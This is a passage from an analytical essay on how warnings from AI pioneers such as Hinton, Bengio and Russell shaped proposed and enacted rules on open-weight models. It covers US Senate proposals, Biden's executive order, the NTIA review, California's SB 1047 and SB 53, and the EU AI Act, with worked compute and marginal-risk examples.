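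Later in the hearing, Bengio was more moderate. He said that he had been a staunch advocate of open source throughout his career, that dangerous code was a tiny minority of what people published, and that the government should define a dangerous system and make sure that developers carefully evaluated future releases against that definition. This is a much weaker demand than a halt to releases, because a developer can pass an evaluation. Bengio did not say which of the two he preferred. He also repeated Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open source if nuclear bombs were software, and Blumenthal called the comparison apt.

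Russell also supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, but he cared most about recalls. If a system broke certain rules, its maker would have to withdraw it from the market until it could show that the system would never break them again. The threat of recall would force companies to understand what they were selling. Meta could not have recalled Llama, its open-weight model, once people had downloaded it. But the proposal would also have burdened closed companies, since Russell wanted recalls for violations ranging from helping terrorists build biological weapons to defaming real people. Marcus had told the senators in May about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, so the most widely used closed models might have been the first recalled under Russell's rule.

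Russell compared open release to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to keep too much of it in one place. He said nobody would think the label freed the company from liability, and the open-source community had to start considering whether it should be liable for what it published. This is a better comparison than Hinton's bomb, because uranium has peaceful uses and a buyer must do further work to make a weapon of it. But governments license the people who handle enriched uranium, and nobody may simply give it away, so a law that followed the analogy closely would end open release for any model it covered.

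Amodei thought existing open models posed fairly limited risks, but he agreed with the other two witnesses that open models were heading in a dangerous direction. The panel included no advocate of open models to respond to them.

Still, the senators' worry about open models cannot have come from the witnesses, because Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about the first version of Llama, which had leaked onto the internet. Blumenthal also proposed a licensing regime before any of the three witnesses spoke that afternoon, though he had read their statements. Hawley's chief fear, which LeCun would also express three months later, was a world in which "one or two or three corporations" controlled AI. He called it "the true nightmare", but continued working with Blumenthal towards a licensing law.

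### Hinton's position on open models

Hinton did not testify, but he had made his view public before Bengio did. Tech Monitor reported his remarks at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in May 2023, where he said that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. He thought that if the technology was going to be dangerous, it might be better for a few big companies, preferably in several countries, to develop it and learn to control it at the same time. He also wanted them forced to put a lot of work into safety checks.

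Hinton had thus already considered the concentration of AI that LeCun would warn about in October, and thought it preferable if the systems were dangerous.

He became more definite at a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024. He still thought a slowdown unrealistic, this time because of economic incentives, so he wanted regulators to concentrate on closing off large language models. He made the Radio Shack comparison and added that bad actors could fine-tune big open models "for all sorts of bad things". The word "ban" comes from the headline of Balakrishnan and McIntyre's article. In the article itself, he urges regulators to close off the models' source code. He must have meant the weights as well, since someone with only the code would still have to pay for training before having a model to fine-tune. He did not say how big a model would have to be, or whether a developer could earn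 an exemption by testing it.

Even so, it is a request for the restriction that open-source advocates feared. After his testimony, Bengio does not look like an innocent whose worries others exploit, either. The men's two requests make the charge easier to test, because readers can compare them with what the government did.

### The licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. It had five parts, according to CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University: licensing, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. The licensing clause, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses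 such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit the company.

At most, part of this came from the pioneers. Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal told a third hearing that all three were a means to legislation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He had suggested the duty to report incidents himself in July, and the witnesses had nodded. Bengio and Russell lent their authority to licensing, but the idea already had supporters. Altman had asked for licences in May, before they did, and CSET's executive director had raised the possibility with a House committee in June. The licensing clause does not include Bengio's own immediate fix, which was to end the release of large pretrained models.

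The clause does not distinguish between open and closed models, so its effect on open release would have depended on the GPT-4 threshold and on how the oversight body read the conditions. No open model had reached GPT-4's level in September 2023, but Meta's Llama 3.1 roughly matched it the following July, so a law written this way would have covered leading open developers within a year. An open developer can test a model before release as well as anyone, but it has no record of what users do and can report only the incidents that somebody tells it about. A strict regulator might have refused a licence for that reason. The national-security part could have been worse for openness. Blumenthal described its purpose as making sure that America was not enabling China, Russia and other adversaries, and people in China can also download open weights.

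The third hearing also produced something like Yandle's coalition. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company had invested heavily in OpenAI, praised the framework and asked for "licenses for advanced AI models". But Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction and that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He would accept stricter licensing only for AI services in high-risk sectors.

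The law blog Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted. In the spring of 2024, four other senators proposed a narrower framework, which also did not become law. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes federal oversight aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, which would apply only to "the very largest and most advanced models".

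### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, during the dispute between LeCun and the other laureates, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which did not need approval from Congress. The order mainly required developers to provide information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could be good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously threaten security. A company training one had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its safety test results, who held the weights and how it protected them. The order did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, openly or otherwise.

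Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. One can check the general threshold against the largest open-weight model that an American company released while the order was in force, the biggest version of Llama 3.1. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

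6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is less than two-fifths of the threshold. LeCun had objected to compute thresholds on principle, but this one did not cover his employer's best open model. A larger successor might have crossed it, and Meta would then have had to describe how it protected weights it was about to release publicly. This would have been awkward, but Meta could still have released them.

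### The review of open weights

The order left the question of open release to a review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. The NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, the month of Hinton's Radio Shack remark. It received 332 comments and held two public events, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, published on 30 July 2024.

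NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options. The government could restrict the availability of model weights, it could keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond, or it could accept or promote openness. NTIA chose the second and recommended against restricting the weights "at this time". It credited open models with benefits to research, competition and privacy.

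The recommendation was only a limited victory for openness. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits and disclosures, and to set thresholds for action, which could include restricting access. The agency found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Evidence could hardly have shown that they would never be appropriate, so much depended on what the government should do while it was uncertain. NTIA cited a long American policy of supporting wide access to digital technology and recommended no immediate restrictions on model weights. Bengio, who thought it dangerous to reassure people without strong evidence, would presumably have made restriction the default.

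### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. It defined this as the risk unique to releasing a model's weights, relative to the risks from existing technologies, including closed models and smaller ones. "Unique" is slightly misleading, because an open model can add to a danger that other tools also create. Marginal risk is more exactly the difference between the expected harm if the developer releases the weights and the expected harm if it doesn't.

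Suppose that 200 gangs a year attempt a certain kind of bank fraud. With search engines and ordinary software, 10% would succeed, committing 20 frauds. With the open and closed models they can already use, 14% succeed, committing 28. A developer is considering releasing a better open-weight model. Its experts estimate that, once users have removed the model's refusals, the success rate will rise to 15% and another 20 gangs will join in, giving 220 × 0.15 = 33 frauds. The model's marginal risk is 33 − 28 = 5 frauds a year, though a newspaper could report all 33, or the 13 more than criminals could commit without AI.

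The answer can even be negative. If the banks use the same model to recognise fraud, and the success rate drops to 12%, the 220 gangs will manage about 26 frauds, fewer than before the release. The calculation doesn't settle the disagreement over attack and defence, but it shows which numbers the two sides should argue about. It also shows what each side leaves out. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't account for what bad actors can do already, and advocates who reply that dangerous information is on the internet anyway don't account for how much easier a model makes it to use.

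The baseline has two problems. First, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so five models in a row could each add five frauds and pass a test that allows five, while together adding 25. Second, closed models belong to the baseline only while their owners allow the misuse. Suppose an owner fixes the weakness the gangs rely on, so that without the new open model their success rate would fall from 14% to 11%, or 22 frauds. If the open model still enables 33, its marginal risk is now 11 rather than the five at which its developer approved the release, and the developer cannot take it back.

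NTIA also raised a timing objection to its own plan. Unless research and monitoring improved, it wrote, evidence that would justify restrictions "might arise only after" somebody had developed or released models with the dangerous capabilities. This delay is a minor problem with a closed model, but once a model's weights are public, the government may be able to restrict only later models.

NTIA's partial answer was to measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. If a closed model is the first to show a dangerous ability, officials can study it there and act before an open model has it. This works only if open models stay behind long enough for the government to act. The review took nine months from the signing of the order, and by 2026 the lag was down to a few months. An evaluator with standing authority could move faster than a public consultation, which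 seems to be why NTIA wanted the capacity in place beforehand. The plan also depends on closed companies letting officials see what their models can do, and on no open developer reaching a dangerous ability first.

### Revocation and the 2025 AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting requirement. The new administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, moved from NTIA's second option to its third. The plan says that developers should decide whether to release their models openly, and that the government should create a supportive environment for developers who do. It also has NTIA help smaller businesses adopt open models.

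The plan supports openness largely for geopolitical reasons. If companies and universities around the world were going to build on open models, the administration wanted those models to be American. This argument differs from NTIA's, and LeCun's opponents had not really addressed it in 2023. It doesn't show that open release is safe, and the plan separately provides for evaluating the most advanced models for national-security risks.

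In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley made another proposal, which would have made evaluation mandatory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A developer who deployed such a model without taking part would owe $1 million for each day the model operated without clearance. A closed company could stop the fines by shutting the model down, but the wording appears to mean that an open developer would keep owing them for as long as other people ran copies. The proposal changed nothing in practice, and federal review of frontier models was still voluntary in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

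### Answers to the four questions

AI pioneers did issue warnings, and two of them went further than critics usually acknowledge by asking the government to limit open release itself. Bengio and Russell testified, and the subcommittee's chairman endorsed Hinton's nuclear comparison when Bengio repeated it. The link between the warnings and the executive order is weaker. The order's text does not mention any scientist by name, and the public dispute when it was signed does not show who persuaded the White House.

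The answer to the third question is mixed. The licensing framework would probably have burdened the best open models from about the middle of 2024, and the 2025 bill could have burdened them severely. The executive order required reports above a computing threshold that Meta's largest open model did not reach. The review that dealt directly with Hinton's request ended in a recommendation against it.

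As for the fourth, only the mild measures took effect, and the main one lasted less than fifteen months. The prospect of stricter rules does not seem to have deterred Meta, either. It released Llama 2 a week before Bengio's testimony and Llama 3.1 a week before NTIA's report.

Between 2023 and 2025, the warnings contributed to federal proposals to restrict open AI, but not to any actual restriction. Critics can fairly reply that a licensing plan came close, since it had sponsors from both parties, Microsoft's approval and a Turing laureate's support, and might well have passed in a more productive Congress. But much the same plan might have emerged without Bengio or Russell. Altman had asked for licences, Graham had compared AI to nuclear plants, and several senators had said in May 2023, before Bengio or Russell testified, that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat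 the mistake.

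## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

Congress enacted none of these proposals, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. Of the six researchers, Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill and LeCun, Li and Ng opposed it, so politicians on either side could quote a famous scientist.

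### What the final text required

Most of the duties fell on developers of very expensive models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

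The dispute was about future models, since no open model of the time reached these figures. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, told TIME in June 2024 that the bill would cover no existing system.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan and publish it with any necessary redactions. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight; or other harms of similar gravity. The tests had to account for what other people might later do to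 the model, including removing its safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The state could also claim damages. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, which a court would judge partly by comparing its safety plan with those of other developers of similar models. This comparison could have hurt open developers if most similar models were closed, because the closed developers' plans would include monitoring users and closing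 accounts, and a plan without either might look inferior.

The definition of critical harm also contained a version of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Unlike NTIA's baseline, which included existing models, it did not count other covered models as "elsewhere", so a developer in California couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. This avoided the problem of the rising baseline, but it could also have penalised a release that added no new risk.

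### An altered model before and after the amendments

Legislators amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and several changes addressed complaints from open-source developers. A hypothetical case shows the difference these changes made. A company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A criminal gang downloads them and spends $50,000 on fine-tuning, which removes the model's refusals and teaches it about industrial control systems. The gang then uses the model to black out a region, causing $600 million of damage.

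The spring version of the bill would have caused problems for the company even before anyone downloaded its model. As the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the company had to be able to shut down the model and all its derivatives, and nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Models without a "hazardous capability" were exempt, but the developer had to decide before training whether a model qualified. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. At first, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. The version of 5 June, preserved by LegiPlex, required "reasonable assurance" instead. An honest company could hardly have met either standard for what strangers might do with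 its weights, so it would probably have kept them private.

The final text has no such exemption, but it limits the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controls. The company would have to be able to shut down copies on its own servers, but not on the gang's. Its liability for the blackout would depend on its conduct before the release. If it had paid experts to fine-tune test copies as an attacker would, and they had got no useful help with such an attack, it would probably have taken reasonable care and owe nothing, even though the tests proved wrong. If it had tested only the version with refusals in place, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a penalty of up to $20 million, a tenth of the computing cost.

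But if the experts' altered copy had planned a workable attack, the company probably could not have lawfully published the weights. It could still have sold access to the model through its own servers, where customers cannot remove the safeguards. So although the bill contained no rule against open weights, it would have forbidden open release, but not closed release, of any model whose safety depended on its safeguards staying in place.

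Someone who spent $40 million fine-tuning a model, using 4 × 10^25 operations, would however have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. The original company's safety plan would still have had to address the possibility that others would use its model to create another dangerous one.

The final text also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. Its list of "covered model derivatives" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The June version had no such minimum. Under a literal reading, the gang's $50,000 copy is neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The Attorney General could still have argued that releasing the original model materially enabled the blackout, but the company could have cited the literal wording in its defense.

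*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's requirements "not onerous". But on whether a developer could answer for altered copies of its model, the analysts wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company reported that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million, begins to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The bill's standard later changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, which eased the problem because a developer can be careful without being able to guarantee the result.

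### The pioneers' claims and the text

Li (2024) published the best-known attack on the bill, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, on 6 August. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete, and that the open-source community would be devastated.

Li's claim was seven weeks out of date. In June, the Assembly committee had proposed excluding copies outside the developer's control and had told the open-source community to "rest easy". Gary Marcus corrected Li in an open letter, and Bengio did so in an op-ed. Li's mistake was slightly more excusable than they allowed, because the June wording listed "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. A later version added that condition. The final text also required operators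 of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. A large company running an open model on rented machines could therefore have lost the use of it, although a student with a downloaded copy could not.

Li also objected that the bill would hold an original developer liable for other people's misuse, and that nobody can predict every use of a model. Marcus answered that developers had to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms, not predict every use. His description was closer to the bill's text, but Li was right that a careless developer could owe damages for a crime someone else committed.

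Ng had made a more careful version of the objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter he wrote after the bill passed the state Senate in May. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He argued that safety is a property of applications, so the law should regulate those. The committee removed the "hazardous capability" clause he was criticizing the next month, so part of his criticism does not apply to the final text.

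The motor analogy works well for most misuse. A bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, so no single manufacturer makes much difference to the bomb. For similar reasons, the bill excludes harm from freely available information, and harm from software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The analogy works less well if a model supplies the hard part of the weapon. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), Russell, Hinton, Bengio and dozens of others asked what the "application" is when a criminal takes a model and uses it to cause massive damage. In that case, no regulated business stands between the developer and the victims, and the criminal is unlikely to follow rules on how models are used.

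Ng's best argument was that developers could not comply, because there was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model to remove its trained refusals. But the same fact weakens the case for releasing a dangerous model, because its developer cannot claim that the safeguards will hold. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

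Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not regard it as an end in itself. He mentioned an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, and pointed out that its developer could never withdraw it. The example is weak support for SB 1047, which did not list that harm and would have covered an image generator only if it had cost over $100 million to train. He argued more convincingly that a democratic process should weigh the risks of highly capable open models against the benefits, so that the most reckless company would not decide for everyone.

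Li also predicted harm to small companies and universities. Marcus replied that a firm able to spend $100 million on one training run is "not exactly 'little-tech'". That is true, but it does not address the effect on small firms and universities that use models large companies have paid to train. If Meta decided that publishing its next model was too risky, a start-up with no legal duties under the bill would still be unable to use it. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added that the bill would kill open development that AI safety research depends on.

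After the August amendments, two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made the same argument about incentives. They wrote that the bill would still push developers of highly capable systems towards closed models, and cited Mozilla's statement on openness. Their argument that people could publish restricted "derivatives" in another state was less convincing, because SB 1047 restricted the companies that trained covered models and placed no duties on someone who altered one cheaply, in California or elsewhere.

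The academics who supported the bill wrote that liability might make companies think more carefully about releasing models, open or closed, but that "this would not be a bad thing." They argued that companies would still decide alone whether to publish weights under the bill, but would have to answer for the decision. The two sides thus agreed to some extent that the bill might reduce releases, but they disagreed about how much and about whether it is a loss when a careful company holds back a model.

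Supporters' descriptions of the bill were mostly accurate. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and "remarkably light-touch". Lawrence Lessig, the fourth signatory, is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, so he is unlikely to oppose openness in general. The four pointed out that the bill created no licensing regime, did not require companies to get a government agency's permission, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not impose strict liability. All of this agrees with the final text, although independent auditors would also have checked the companies' work. The June version was stricter and came fairly close to licensing, because from 2028 it would have required a certificate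 from an accredited auditor before release.

The larger group of academics made the bill sound narrower than it was. They listed four conditions for liability, including mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but the state could also seek penalties when a violation caused a single injury or created an imminent threat.

The four professors complained that AI that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. Ng later made the opposite point when he complained about hair-braiding rules. LeCun's opposition was less detailed. He was the 208th of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* (2024), which asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle open-source development and investment, but did not discuss any specific clause. The first three signatories were computer scientists at Berkeley, where Russell teaches.

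### How politicians used the scientists

The Assembly committee's analysis is the clearest sign so far that the warnings of 2023 reached legislators. To explain why regulation was urgent, the analysts quoted the pause letter at length and named Russell among its signatories. They also quoted the extinction statement and described Hinton and Bengio as "godfathers" of modern AI. The statement proposed no policy, but a year after the two men signed it, a legislative committee was using it to argue for a specific law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors.

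This is close to what LeCun meant by ammunition, except that nobody was misusing the scientists' words. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill themselves. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from State Senator Scott Wiener's office, described them as the two most cited AI researchers of all time and quoted Hinton's wish for "legislation with real teeth". A month and a half earlier, Hinton had signed a letter praising the same bill as light-touch. The release did not mention that LeCun, the third scientist usually called a "godfather" of AI, opposed the bill. Fortune disclosed beneath Bengio's op-ed that Wiener's office had facilitated it.

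Opponents of the bill had the support of Li, the "godmother" of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" after eight other members of Congress had asked for a veto. In a statement preserved on Longterm Wiki, Pelosi referred readers to Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic", and to Li's warning about the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised Lofgren's criticism and a statement of opposition from AI researchers at the University of California.

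A scientist's fame can therefore help defeat a rule as well as pass one. Critics who object when politicians invoke Hinton should also object to Pelosi's use of Li, particularly since the op-ed Pelosi recommended misdescribed the shutdown duty. Expertise in neural networks was little help on that point, which anyone could check by reading the definition.

### Money on both sides

TIME reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was running a website that urged people to write to the legislature against the bill. World Labs had raised $230 million in total, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, but he also worked for Meta, whose open models the bill might eventually have covered. Three people from Andreessen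 Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm also signed.

Opponents made similar accusations. One signatory of the veto letter wrote that supporters had set up companies to profit from SB 1047, but did not name any. The head of Nous Research, which works on open models, called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by "powerful monopolies".

The large companies did not behave as though SB 1047 would benefit them. OpenAI, the best-known seller of closed models, urged the governor not to sign it, arguing that safety rules should be federal. The main technology trade associations also opposed the bill. Anthropic worked on amendments that reduced developers' legal exposure, then declined to say explicitly whether it supported the result. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large models, supported the bill, though he called that a tough decision. SB 1047 had many supporters with moral motives, whom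 Yandle calls "Baptists", but few visible ones who stood to profit, whom he calls "bootleggers". On his theory, that would help explain why it never became law.

The politicians had interests of their own. Fortune noted that Wiener had been eyeing Pelosi's seat in Congress and might one day have to run against her daughter for it.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected above all to judging a model's danger by its size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the biggest ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.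 He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto message does not mention open source. Ng nevertheless celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), writing that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised. He thanked LeCun for his advocacy and Li and her Stanford institute for connecting with politicians, and called Marc Andreessen influential. These people may well have persuaded Newsom in private, but his published reasons only partly support their position. His complaint about risky uses resembles Ng's view that the law should regulate applications. But if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more models, including the cheap open ones that SB 1047 left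 alone. Wiener had some reason to complain that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked Li, who had ended her op-ed by offering to work with Wiener, to help lead a group of researchers who would propose better rules. The group published the final version of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, which strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, around the group's findings the following month. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as a blueprint for other states, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

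The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which meet that threshold and had annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that breaks these rules, or makes misleading statements about its risks, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

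SB 53 also applies to open-weight developers, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. But it does not require them to do things they cannot do. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but not published ones. The law contains no shutdown duty, no ban on releasing a risky model and no liability for what strangers do with a copy. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold mainly has to publish basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with little compute is not a frontier developer, because the definition counts only the compute that person has used or intends to use.

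SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, as the invented blackout shows. If the company's experts had found that an altered copy could plan the attack, SB 1047 would probably have stopped the company from publishing the weights. Under SB 53 it could publish them, as long as it also published a truthful summary of the assessment and followed its own framework. It might not have to report the blackout either. Assuming nobody was hurt, the $600 million in damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, and the clause on cyberattacks covers models acting without meaningful human oversight, not models that help a gang.

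The legislature credited the report in its findings, writing that the group had recommended "sound principles" and that the report and hearing testimony reflected advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, also observed that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. Ng had thanked Li for helping to defeat SB 1047, which he said was based on science fiction. A year later, legislators cited the report, which she had co-led, in support of SB 53, a law that lists biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers it addresses.

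### The four questions for both measures

For SB 1047, the answers to the first two questions are clearly yes. Three pioneers campaigned for the bill, and legislative staff had already cited their earlier warnings as grounds for it. The warnings probably mattered more here than they had in Washington, though the bill also had organised sponsors, and one poll found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it. The bill would have burdened open release only for future models above its thresholds, and the amendments greatly reduced that burden. It never took effect, but the founder of Nous Research wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California in response to the bill.

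SB 53 did take effect, and it followed the same warnings, but its findings don't mention Hinton or Bengio. For scientific authority, legislators cited a report co-led by Li, a pioneer who had opposed SB 1047. If the warnings of 2023 helped produce SB 53, so did her opposition to the earlier bill. The law leaves developers free to publish their weights, and its burden on open developers is mostly paperwork, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford.

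## The EU AI Act and Yoshua Bengio's official roles

In Washington and Sacramento, the pioneers testified, signed letters and campaigned, but other people drafted the rules. In Europe, Bengio chaired a group of experts that drafted part of the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU. Bengio also led an international review of the evidence on AI risks, which governments had requested.

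### What the Act requires of open developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer need not be European or charge money. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats uploading a model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as one way of placing it on the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

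The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the Act's text, lists four duties for all providers of such models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, and from the requirement that foreign providers appoint a representative in the EU. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. Open-weight developers who keep their data secret probably dislike the summary most, but it serves copyright holders and has little to do with warnings of catastrophe.

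The exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk". This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The extra duties matter more than the lost exemptions, since a company that can afford so much training can afford to document it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other breaches. An open developer has to do most of the risk reduction before release.

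### A small model and a very large one

Suppose that a start-up in Lyon publishes a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Llama 3.1, training took

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

This is above the threshold for a general-purpose model but only about a sixtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, the start-up needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but does not have to ask permission, test for dangerous capabilities or monitor users. A competitor selling access to an identical closed model would have more paperwork, so the Act favours open models at this level.

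Llama 3.1 fell below Biden's and California's thresholds, but its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold. Its licence would not have qualified for the exemptions anyway, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. A developer releasing an equally large model today would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, and carry out all the extra duties.

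The developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable despite its size. This argument would be strong for Llama 3.1 by late 2026, since newer models have long overtaken it. The Commission's guidelines rule out exempting a capable model on the ground that safeguards make it harmless. The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. LeCun's objection to fixed compute thresholds applies only partly to the Act, because the Act allows exceptions and requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary. However, the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

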